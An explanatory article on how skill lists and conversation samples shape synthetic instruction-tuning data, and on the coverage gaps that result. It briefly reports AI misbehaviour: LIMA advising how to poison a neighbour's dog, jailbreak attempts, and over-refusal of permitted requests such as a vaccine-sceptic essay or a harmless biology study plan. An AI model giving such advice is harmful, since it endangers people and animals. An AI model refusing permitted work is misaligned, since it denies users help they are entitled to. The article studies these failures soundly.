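# Synthetic instruction data and gaps in skill coverage in alignment training sets

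## How a skill list becomes a training set

Instruction tuning further trains a language model on pairs of requests and good responses so that it behaves as an assistant. Pairs written wholly or partly by a language model, called the teacher model, are synthetic instruction data. To decide what the requests should ask for, many developers work from a list of skills and topics, which may come from one model's suggestions or from a small sample of conversations. If a kind of request is missing from the list, it may also be missing from the training data, and the assistant may then handle it badly.

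### From base model to assistant

A developer first trains a network to predict the next piece of text over an enormous corpus. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

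Instruction tuning is the first step in that conversion. The model still learns to predict the next piece of text, but now every text is a request followed by a good answer. Preference training usually comes next. People, or a model standing in for them, compare answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model towards the sort they preferred. Refusal training adds requests that the assistant should decline, with responses that decline them. Developers also mix in harmless requests, because the model can otherwise start refusing those that resemble harmful ones, a problem called over-refusal. For example, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), a study of how training methods shape refusals, used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

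Models now write much of this material. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the shift to synthetic data is making these later stages less labour-intensive. Lambert judges that synthetic generation has "largely won" for instruction data, because strong models write better answers than most people can at scale, except on the hardest reasoning problems. Some developers use both sources. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a custom set that combines human-written prompts with instructions from stronger teacher models. Lambert's reason concerns the quality of answers, though, and a model can answer every question well even when the questions are poorly chosen.

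### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

The method that made this cheap comes from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers and their labmates wrote a starting pool of 175 tasks by hand, each with one instruction and one worked example. They drew eight instructions at a time from the pool (six human-written and two machine-written, once there were some) and had GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, write similar ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction. Filters removed near-duplicates and malformed items, and the rest joined the pool. This process repeated until it had produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples.

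Training GPT-3 on its own output raised its score for overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 tasks it had not seen. An early InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human annotations and private user data, scored 40.8. An author checked 200 of the generated examples and found only 54% valid in every field.

To describe the variety of the set, Wang and colleagues parsed each instruction for its main verb and that verb's direct object, such as "write" and "essay". The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, made up 14% of the set, and the team concluded that the instructions were quite diverse. That figure makes the set look a little more diverse than it is, because only 26,559 of the instructions had a verb and object to find. The same combinations make up about 28% of those. Counting verbs also doesn't show whether the set contains what users will ask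 for. In their section on limitations, the team expected the gains to favour tasks that are frequent in pretraining text, with possible brittleness on "uncommon and creative instructions", but they did not measure this.

A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, reused the same 175 seed pairs, simplified the pipeline and replaced GPT-3 with a stronger teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They generated 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500 and used them to tune Meta's small LLaMA 7B model. In the documentation for the project's code repository, Stanford Alpaca, the team called its data much more diverse than the Self-Instruct set and supported this with another plot of verbs and objects. Five student authors then compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

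The requests in that comparison came from the Self-Instruct evaluation set, which the Self-Instruct team had written. The seeds came from the same lab. If nobody in that group thought of some kind of request, it could be missing from both the seeds and the test, and its absence would not lower the score. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. Later work still uses both the seeds and Alpaca's data. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a method for self-generated instructions, starts from the 175 seeds, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* takes its 16,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca.

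### One request through the chain

Suppose a tenant pastes in a lease clause and an email from the landlord, and asks whether the landlord describes the clause correctly. The request's topic is housing, and the skill it calls for is checking one text against another. Topic and skill can vary separately. Checking a shopping list against a recipe takes the same skill, while drafting a polite complaint to the landlord has the same topic but takes a different skill.

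A request like the tenant's can enter the training data only if some source supplies it. One option is to ask a model. *INSTRUCT-SKILLMIX* (Kaur, Park and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4-Turbo list topics and then the skills each topic needs, but a model may not mention document checking. Another option is to sample real conversations, though the sample may not include a tenant. Human experts can also overlook skills. For *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which used only 1,000 training examples, the researchers wrote some of the prompts themselves, taking ideas from their own interests and those of their friends. If none of them had dealt with a lease dispute, those prompts would not have covered one.

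Next the developer sorts the raw suggestions into a taxonomy, an organised list used to generate requests. Skills lost at this step are easy to overlook because nothing visibly disappears. For example, "checking a document against someone's account of it" is filed under "reading comprehension". The teacher model receives only the broader label, so it writes the familiar kind of comprehension exercise, a passage followed by questions.

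*Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns a skill list into requests. It picks combinations of skills and, for each skill, retrieves examples from an existing corpus as raw material for a new request. It spreads its choices evenly over the available examples, but it can't retrieve any for a skill that the corpus lacks. Rare requests can also go unused even when they exist. *ALMA* (2024) scaled up the loop from *Self-Instruct* to turn 5,000 seed prompts into 100 million synthetic ones. These included a small number of uncommon prompts, which common ones would have swamped in a uniform random sample. *ALMA* therefore sorted the prompts into a million clusters and took one prompt from each chosen cluster. A round of 50,000 prompts still draws from only 5% of the clusters.

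There can be gaps even within a single task. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 write sentences for a grammatical error detection task, it usually wrote grammatical ones, so few of the examples contained errors. They avoided this by having it pick the label first and then write a sentence to match.

Filtering sometimes removes more than the developer intended. Wang and colleagues discarded instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", because a text-only model usually cannot handle what those words refer to. This filter is sensible, but it also removes questions about graph theory. Zhou and colleagues dropped forum answers shorter than 1,200 characters to keep the style of a helpful assistant. A rule like theirs would delete a one-line answer such as "No, clause 4 gives you thirty days", even though that may be the best reply to a tenant's question.

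Even a request that survives these steps may do little for the trained model. Developers choose when to stop training by looking at held-out examples, and Zhou and colleagues took theirs, 50 prompts, from the same group that wrote 200 of the training prompts. Anything that group had not thought of could not affect the choice. Repeated rounds of synthetic training can make the problem worse. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a method from educational testing to estimate a model's mastery of separate skills from its pattern of answers, before and after accumulated synthetic training. Well-supported skills tended to get stronger, while weak ones often improved little or got worse. Weak skills are not quite the same as skills missing from the data, but the finding suggests that an early imbalance may persist.

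### Coverage, diversity and balance

Three words do most of the work in arguments about such datasets, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable. Diversity is how much the items differ from one another. Balance is how evenly they are spread over the categories the dataset contains. Coverage is the share of some stated reference set that the dataset contains at all. With a reference set $R$ of categories and $n_r$ items in category $r$, the simplest version is

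$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{r \in R : n_r > 0\}|}{|R|}.$$

Of the three, only coverage needs $R$. That makes it the harder quantity to compute and the only one that can register an absence.

A developer might care about ten kinds of request and have 900 examples, 100 for each of nine kinds, such as recipes, code and travel plans. The tenth kind, a user's follow-up question, has no examples. No two examples are alike, so diversity is high, and balance over the nine kinds is perfect, but coverage is 0.9. Adding a thousand varied recipes would make the recipes more diverse, but coverage would still be 0.9.

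LIMA shows how a varied training set can still miss a skill, in this case multi-turn conversation. Zhou and colleagues drew their 1,000 examples from question-and-answer forums, how-to articles, fiction prompts and their own writing, but every example was a single request with a single answer. In ten live conversations, the trained model failed on 15 of 42 turns. The team then added 30 dialogues, trained again from the base model, and held ten new conversations that started from the same prompts. The new model failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of replies the team rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Ten conversations is a small test and the team did the rating, but a drop in failures from over a third to about 2% is hard to explain by chance or lenient rating.

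A coverage gap is a kind of request that matters in use but is absent or nearly absent from the data, so which gaps are found depends on who decides what matters. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026) starts from a goal that the user states and clarifies. The system breaks the goal into subgoals, assesses the dataset against them, and reports the gaps. For a medical goal, it might recommend collecting more cardiology examples. If nobody thinks of a subgoal at the start, the system cannot report it as a gap later. The same problem arises when a developer checks a dataset against the taxonomy used to generate it, because coverage will be close to complete almost by construction, whatever the taxonomy left out.

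### What has to be true for the worry to hold

The worry about skill lists combines three claims that need separate tests. The first is that the list lacks skills or topics that users will need. The second is that the data generated from the list lack them too. The third is that the trained model behaves worse where the data are missing.

A skill list, the data generated from it and the model trained on that data can have different gaps, so evidence about one does not carry over to the others. An incomplete list can still yield fairly complete data because, as Kaur and colleagues point out, answering a request built around two named skills will draw on many unnamed ones. A complete list can yield data with gaps, as the filters above show. A model trained on data that lacks a skill can still perform that skill well, as the main objection predicts.

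Zhou and colleagues named that objection the superficial alignment hypothesis. They write that "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training only teaches the model which format to use with users. On this view, a skill missing from the instruction data matters little, because the model would have to learn it in pretraining anyway. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the idea that instruction tuning mainly draws out existing abilities a dominant perspective. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and holds that no amount of later training can draw out a capability that pretraining never supplied. Lambert agrees that base models set most of a final model's potential but rejects the word "superficial". He argues that a few thousand examples can raise a model's scores on chat benchmarks without improving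 harder capabilities.

Part of the dispute comes from vague terms, and Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to pin them down. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance when it can use the model:

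$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program may contain training examples, adjustments to the weights or just a clever prompt, and all of these count toward its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. A program of about 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of the tasks tested.

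Stated this way, the hypothesis only partly answers the worry about gaps. Vergara-Browne and colleagues search for their short programs with methods that typically use training data from the task in question. They find that a little information about a task can improve performance on it a great deal, but when there is a coverage gap, the developer supplies none. LIMA could hold a conversation of sorts before its fine-tuning data included any dialogues, so much of the ability came from pretraining. It still failed on more than a third of its turns until someone noticed the gap and wrote or edited thirty examples to fill it. Such gaps may take only a few examples to close, yet remain for as long as nobody knows about them.

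The objection is weaker for refusals. Pretraining may well teach a model to recognise a dangerous request, but the developer chooses which requests it should refuse, and the model has to get that policy from somewhere. LIMA's training set had 13 examples of partial or complete refusal. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. When asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food so that it would look natural, it recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. Zhou and colleagues did not report a version trained without the 13 examples, so nobody can tell from this experiment how much those examples contributed to the 80%.

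## Lists drawn from a sample of conversations

A developer can list skills by looking at what people have already asked for, instead of asking a model which skills matter. Kaur and colleagues, who had GPT-4-Turbo list skills for Instruct-SkillMix, also tried a variant that took its skills from 6,200 existing examples. However, a sample can miss some skills by chance, and later processing can drop rare skills that the sample included.

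### How often a sample misses a skill

Suppose a skill occurs in a share $p$ of all conversations, and a developer draws $n$ conversations at random. Each draw misses the skill with probability $1-p$, so the whole sample misses it with probability

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-p)^n.$$

With $n = 6{,}200$, the sample misses a skill found in 1 of every 1,000 conversations about 0.2% of the time, and a skill found in 1 of every 10,000 about 54% of the time. To reduce the 54% to 5%, the developer would need about 30,000 conversations.

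A skill that rare affects few conversations, but there can be many such skills. If 1,000 skills each occurred in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and no two occurred in the same one, together they would account for 10% of all conversations. A sample of 6,200 conversations would miss about 538 of these skills, so the finished list would lack the skill needed in about 5.4% of conversations.

In practice nobody knows these shares in advance. The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, gets round this by counting the skills that turn up exactly once. If there are $N_1$ of those, then

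$$\text{share of conversations needing an unseen skill} \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

Suppose a developer reads 100 conversations, each calling for one skill, and 12 of the skills appear only once. The developer can estimate that about 12% of further conversations will need a skill that isn't on the list. This is because 12 of the 100 conversations call for a skill that none of the other 99 does, and a new conversation is in much the same position as any one of the 100 compared with the rest. The estimate also works for the 1,000 rare skills. If all other skills are common, about 334 skills should appear exactly once in 6,200 conversations, and 334 divided by 6,200 is 5.4%.

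The estimate indicates how large the gap is but not which skills are missing. It also applies only to the population the developer sampled.

### Rare skills that the sample does catch

Raw skill labels are numerous and repetitive, so developers usually group them. A common method is to turn each label into a vector and apply k-means clustering, which chooses a fixed number of centres to minimize the sum of squared distances from each label to its nearest centre. A few unusual labels add little to that sum, so the method rarely gives them their own centre. For example, three labels about checking documents may share a cluster with 400 about answering questions on a passage, and a model asked to name the cluster will probably call it "reading comprehension".

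Privacy rules remove rare items on purpose. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to summarise conversations without exposing what any one person wrote. The tool keeps a cluster only if it contains enough conversations from enough different accounts. This is reasonable, because a cluster of one could identify someone. But the Good-Turing estimate relies on the number of items seen once, so an outsider who has only the published clusters can't work out how much those clusters miss.

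Frequency is also a poor guide to importance. Very few people describe the early signs of a stroke to a chatbot, but a bad answer could kill one of them, whereas a bad answer about a recipe does almost no harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 6,200 messages would contain no signs of psychosis or mania about 54% of the time. It would usually contain a few suicidal messages, about three on average, which clustering could easily merge with ordinary requests for emotional support. Still, possible psychosis or mania showed up in 0.07% of users active in a given week, which would be about half a million of the 700 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*.

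Such messages are hard to find in the logs. If they occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector that catches every true case and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will return about 100 false alarms for each true case. In addition to measuring usage, OpenAI wrote taxonomies of sensitive conversations, asked outside clinicians to review them, and built tests from cases that models were likely to get wrong. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the earlier GPT-5 scored 27% for compliance with the desired behaviour and the updated one scored 92%, according to OpenAI's automated grading. The size of that improvement needs some caution because OpenAI set the standard, built the test and trained the model. In a different but more independent comparison, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

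### How Anthropic extracted 3,307 values

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) documents every step from a sample of conversations to a finished taxonomy. The taxonomy lists values, meaning any normative considerations that guide a response, such as "human wellbeing" or "factual accuracy". A pipeline for skills would have much the same steps.

The team, most of them at Anthropic, took a random sample of 700,000 conversations held on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai from 18 to 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the assistant in 91% of them. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then rated how much subjective judgement each conversation required on a four-level scale. For example, "What's the capital of France?" is level 1 and "Should I change careers?" is level 4. The team kept the 308,210 conversations (44%) rated level 3 or 4.

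That filter makes sense for studying values but would be bad for building a skill list. The rating prompt puts debugging a function at level 2, so the filter discards it. The filter would probably also discard a tenant's question about whether a landlord has described a lease clause correctly, since reading the lease can settle it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the remaining conversations and named the values in the assistant's messages, using one to four words for each. It had instructions to include values that the assistant only implied, for instance by how it redirected a request. If a user complained about a mismatched role at work and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". The average conversation got four labels. The pipeline then removed labels that appeared in only one or a few conversations and checked the rest for private information. This left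 3,307 values.

The team clustered the values with k-means, had a model name the clusters, and then edited the names by hand. The first round produced 266 clusters, with about 12 values in each on average. Further rounds reduced these to 26 and finally to five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal values.

Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and the labels matched human judgement 98.8% of the time. This supports the labels for ordinary conversations, but 80 conversations are far too few to show whether the pipeline recognises values that occur once in several thousand. The team did not measure how often the reviewers agreed with one another.

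The main sample was large enough to capture rare values. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, while three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than 0.04%, or about 120 conversations. The list includes undesirable values such as "sexual exploitation" and "amorality". Most of these occurred in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30, and they helped the team find possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

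For much rarer values, the removal rule matters more than sampling chance. A value present in 1 of every 100,000 conversations would appear about three times in a sample this size, and it would be missing from the sample only about 5% of the time. A rule that removed values found in fewer than five conversations would exclude it about 80% of the time.

### What one model's values leave out

The list includes only considerations that Claude showed, so it omits any that Claude never showed, even if many users needed them. Huang and colleagues also collected 2,483 values expressed by users, which might have filled some of the gaps, but for privacy reasons they counted only values that users stated outright, and 54.9% of the conversations had none. Neither list would include a need that the user left unstated and Claude failed to notice.

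However, the list is wider than the set of values Anthropic would want its model to have, partly because of the labelling. When a user asks for a prayer, the pipeline may record "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values, although it belongs to the text the user requested. Huang and colleagues treat this as a difficulty in interpreting their results, but it helps coverage because users' requests bring in considerations that the model would not have raised by itself.

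A different model would have produced a somewhat different list. In a separate sample, "academic rigor" and "emotional authenticity" were among the ten most common values for Claude 3 Opus but not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet, which shared eight of their top ten. Opus also strongly resisted users' values in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People used Opus more for academic and creative writing, which explains some of these differences, but the models still differed on similar tasks.

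*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reuses 48 values from the taxonomy, chosen to suit the everyday moral dilemmas in its study of how models argue. The paper warns that the taxonomy reflects values from assistant-style chats with one family of models. Huang and colleagues add that short English labels may underrepresent other cultures.

Anthropic's later study *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, compared languages directly. It used 309,815 conversations from two weeks in May, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The sample was split equally across three newer models and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Equal sampling is a good way to cover rare groups when the developer knows which ones to look for, because the least common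 of the 20 languages gets as many conversations as English. The study found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian.

The team merged the existing 3,307 values by hand into 339, rather than extracting a new list, and had Claude mark each one as present or absent. The checklist came from a sample taken 15 months earlier and dominated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it would not include a value that first appeared in Hindi conversations with a 2026 model.

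### From values to test requests

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used the 3,307 values to generate test requests. They wanted to find flaws in model specs, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A developer could generate training requests in the same way.

The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs of values and, for each pair, asked models to write a user request that forces a trade-off between the two. One request, written for the pair "responsible creativity" and "moral instruction", was for an exciting story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. The models also wrote variants in which the user favors one value or the other, which tripled the number of requests. More than 410,000 remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete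 outputs.

Pairing values at random removes the effect of how often they appeared in the original conversations. If every value was equally likely to be drawn, each appeared in about 90 pairs, so a value seen in 30 conversations was paired about as often as "helpfulness". The 150,000 pairs therefore covered nearly all the individual values, although they were less than 3% of the 5.5 million possible pairs. Random pairing cannot restore a value that the earlier pipeline had deleted.

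Zhang and colleagues took other steps to keep the set varied. They noticed that each model generated some topics more often than others, so they split the work between Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. They removed near-duplicates with k-center instead of k-means. K-center repeatedly picks the request farthest from everything already picked, so it tends to keep isolated requests.

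Twelve models then answered the requests, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values. For a request $x$ built from values $v_1$ and $v_2$, with $r_i^v$ as the score of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement is the larger of two standard deviations:

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v).$$

More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement. The team treated this disagreement as a sign that a spec gives unclear guidance, and checked this against OpenAI's published spec. In a random sample of 1,000 requests, at least two of three judge models found a possible violation by all five OpenAI models 1.1% of the time. Among requests on which those five models disagreed strongly, the rate was 5.1%. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the higher rate for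 requests with strong disagreement fits the team's explanation.

Searching only for disagreement between models misses any fault they all share. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues interpret the spec as permitting such an essay.

The generating models introduced another gap. Zhang and colleagues report that the set has too few genuine biological and chemical risks, because safety measures blocked many of the riskier generation requests. Among the biology requests that did get through, they found many refusals of harmless ones, such as a request for a synthetic biology study plan. This imbalance makes the set more useful for finding over-refusal than dangerous compliance. If a developer used it for refusal training, the training data would include few of the biological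 and chemical requests the model most needs to refuse, even if the value list covered those risks.

### Who is in the public samples

Developers without a large product of their own often use public collections of conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one of the best known, *WildChat*, by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their transcripts. People used the chatbot through Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and datasets, so the volunteers had come across such a page and didn't mind strangers reading their chats. Someone with a lease dispute or a medical worry might well have gone elsewhere.

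According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), WildChat contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, of which 478,498 (46%) are in English. It covers 68 languages, and *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) found that the main use varied between them. Search was the largest category in Dutch, Portuguese and Russian, while a category called support was the largest in English, German and Japanese. A list taken only from the English conversations would get those proportions wrong for many other users. Some of the content also reflects the particular users the site attracted. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, shows a distinct cluster of requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

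*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) took its million conversations from a demonstration page for the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) counts 25 models and up to 210,000 unique IP addresses. The conversations date from April to August 2023, and 777,453 of them (78%) are tagged as English. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start.

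A sample full of attempts to provoke a model is more useful for deciding what the model should refuse than for deciding what else it should be able to do. Researchers often filter such attempts out. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* drops WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, along with those that ended in an immediate refusal, before sampling 100,000 of the rest. This is sensible for a study of ordinary failures, but a list drawn from those 100,000 would lack many of the borderline requests that refusal training depends on.

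The missed-skill formula assumes independent draws, but conversations in public logs are far from independent. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a larger release, WildChat-4.8M, and in one cleaning step removed 677,000 conversations that came from only 3,099 hashed internet addresses, more than 200 each. The later months also had huge spikes of apparently non-conversational traffic, so the study kept only conversations from before September 2024. Repeated use by the same people makes a sample less informative than the same number of independent conversations. If 620 people contribute ten conversations each and always ask for the same sort of thing, the sample has 6,200 conversations but only 620 independent draws. The chance that it misses a skill needed by 1 in 1,000 people is then about 54%, while the formula gives 0.2%.

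Companies can draw on far more users, but each company's products attract different ones. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations, while programming made up a relatively small share. Their data covered 1.5 million consumer conversations. On Claude.ai, coding accounted for 36% of the sample in the September 2025 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's recurring study of how people use its models. It was still the largest use in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. A developer who sampled Claude.ai in proportion to traffic would therefore get a list with many more programming skills than one who sampled ChatGPT the same way, even if neither made a sampling error.

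The Economic Index also gives some idea of how much a large sample misses. In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 different work tasks on Claude.ai, and the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that this share had fallen to 19% by February. Yet almost every task in the new sample had appeared in an earlier one, which is roughly what a low Good-Turing estimate would predict. However, the Index matches conversations to O*NET, the US government's catalogue of job tasks, so it can't detect kinds of use that aren't in the catalogue.

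Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) samples conversations at a higher rate, which reduces the chance of missing a rare use among current customers. A higher rate doesn't reveal requests that people have stopped making. Someone who gets bad answers about a lease may take the next question to a lawyer, so a model's weakness at checking documents can make those requests rarer in the logs.

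## Model-written requests compared with real ones

A developer who has no useful logs can have a model write the requests. Researchers have compared model-written requests with ones people made for the same purpose, to find out what the model-written ones leave out. They have done this with test questions for a university chatbot, with models playing users, and with counselling dialogues. The counselling comparison concerns training data directly, because developers train support models on synthetic counselling dialogues. The other two are relevant only by analogy, assuming that whatever a model leaves out of a test set, it would probably leave out of a training set too.

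### What students asked about

A faculty at the Warsaw University of Technology has a chatbot that answers students' questions by looking up pages in the faculty's documents. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) tested its page search on two sets of questions. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the documents, and 89 students listed 322 questions they had recently needed answered. Two annotators sorted the students' questions into 18 categories, then sorted the model's questions into the same 18 categories.

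| Category | Students' questions | Model-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| Class schedule | 27.0% | 8.3% |
| Academic calendar | 7.5% | none |
| Internships | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Thesis procedures | 1.2% | 6.3% |

The model-written set covers 17 of the 18 categories, but the missing one accounts for about one in thirteen of the students' questions. A shortage of material doesn't explain the gap, because the chatbot's documents included the academic calendar, which was the right page for a quarter of the student questions that a single page could answer.

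For a training set, the other differences in proportion matter less. A developer might well want more thesis questions than students ask, to train the assistant on enough of them. A bigger worry is that no single page answered 157 of the students' questions (49%), because they depended on live data or personal circumstances, or were too vague. Gemini Notebook wrote each question from a document, so every question had an answer there. A training set built this way would contain no cases where the assistant should ask for details or admit that it can't find the answer.

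The two sets differ in size, which might by itself make their proportions differ. To check, Kucia and Gawlik used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares two sets of shares $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 bits for identical shares and 1 bit for shares that don't overlap. The divergence between the model's questions and the students' questions was 0.203 bits. Kucia and Gawlik also drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 questions from the model-written set and compared each with the full set. The typical divergence was 0.016 bits, and 95% of the subsets fell between 0.007 and 0.031.

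A small model-written set has nearly the same mix as a large one. A subset of 165 questions covered 93% of the 17 categories on average, and further questions mainly drew on more documents. Generating more from the same source brings the set closer to the model's own mix, which differs from the students'. The students' mix is also noisy because each student supplied several questions, but even if the 322 questions counted as only 89 independent ones, chance would account for roughly 0.03 bits. The test doesn't show whether different instructions would help, because the pair used Gemini Notebook with its default settings.

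The mismatch would have led to a poor choice of search method. The method that did best on the model's questions put a correct page among its first five results 89.6% of the time. On the students' questions it scored 52.7%, the same as the fastest method, and took eight times as long. Both methods did worse than returning the same five popular pages for every question, which would have scored 54.5%.

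### How people ask

The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and Gemini Notebook's averaged 15.7. One student wrote only "Timetable?", whereas Gemini Notebook wrote full sentences. Some of this difference may come from the survey, since people put less effort into a form than into a conversation, but a comparison based on real chats also found that people are terser than models.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) had 24 models play users in coding and writing tasks. They took each user's goal from a real WildChat conversation and had the simulated user pursue it with an assistant. The experiment shows whether a model pursues a goal the way people do. Because the topics came from real people, it can't show which topics a model would have left out.

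Another model described how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The researchers turned these descriptions into vectors and grouped them into 500 clusters. If $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

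It is large when the simulator rarely does things that real users often do, which is the failure that resembles a coverage gap. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the backward version, which is large when the simulator often does things that real users rarely do. JS divergence responds to both. These are some of the JS values:

| Who plays the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
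| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |

The first row shows the distance between two groups of real users. The best simulator for coding was nearly nine times as far from real users as the two groups were from each other, and the best for writing was about twenty times as far. UserLM-8b, the best for writing, is a small model trained on WildChat, so it may have seen some of the test conversations. The values aren't comparable with those from Warsaw, which describe topics rather than behaviour and use far fewer categories.

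When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated users on coding, real users dominated the clusters of terse messages and blunt instructions, while the model dominated those full of greetings, thanks and enthusiasm. Mehri and colleagues also found that simulators were fairly close to people in what they requested and the background they gave, but differed more in tone and conversational moves. These differences are less alarming for skill coverage, since a blunt request and a polite one can call for the same skill. In a preliminary test on writing, the base version of one small Qwen model came closer to real users than the version trained as an assistant. If that holds more widely, the models that developers usually choose as teachers may be worse at writing like users because they have learned to write like assistants.

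Counselling is a harder case because each side has to react to the other. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared synthetic dialogues from several pipelines with ESConv, a set of 1,300 real chats between people in distress and trained peer supporters. The most common emotion labels on the real help-seekers' messages were "neutral" and "gratitude", while those on the synthetic patients' messages were "self-doubt", "fear" and "anxiety", which together made up about a third of the synthetic labels. About 67% of the real conversations ended on a positive note, compared with 7% to 88% in the synthetic sets, depending on how the developers had set up the generation.

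Supporters in ESConv also talked about their own experiences more often, in 11.9% of their turns compared with at most 2.5% for the synthetic counsellors. In two other datasets in the same comparison, one of demonstrations by professionals and one that keeps the turns of real counsellors, self-disclosure makes up only 1.2% of counsellor turns. Peer supporters apparently share their experiences much more than professionals do, and the synthetic counsellors resemble the professionals, so the difference may not be a coverage gap. It's also unclear whether anyone should train an assistant to talk about experiences it hasn't had.

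The evidence is better for a leftover category that includes greetings and small talk. This category makes up 10.5% to 40.9% of counsellor turns in the three datasets with human counsellors, compared with 0.4% to 6.1% in the synthetic ones.

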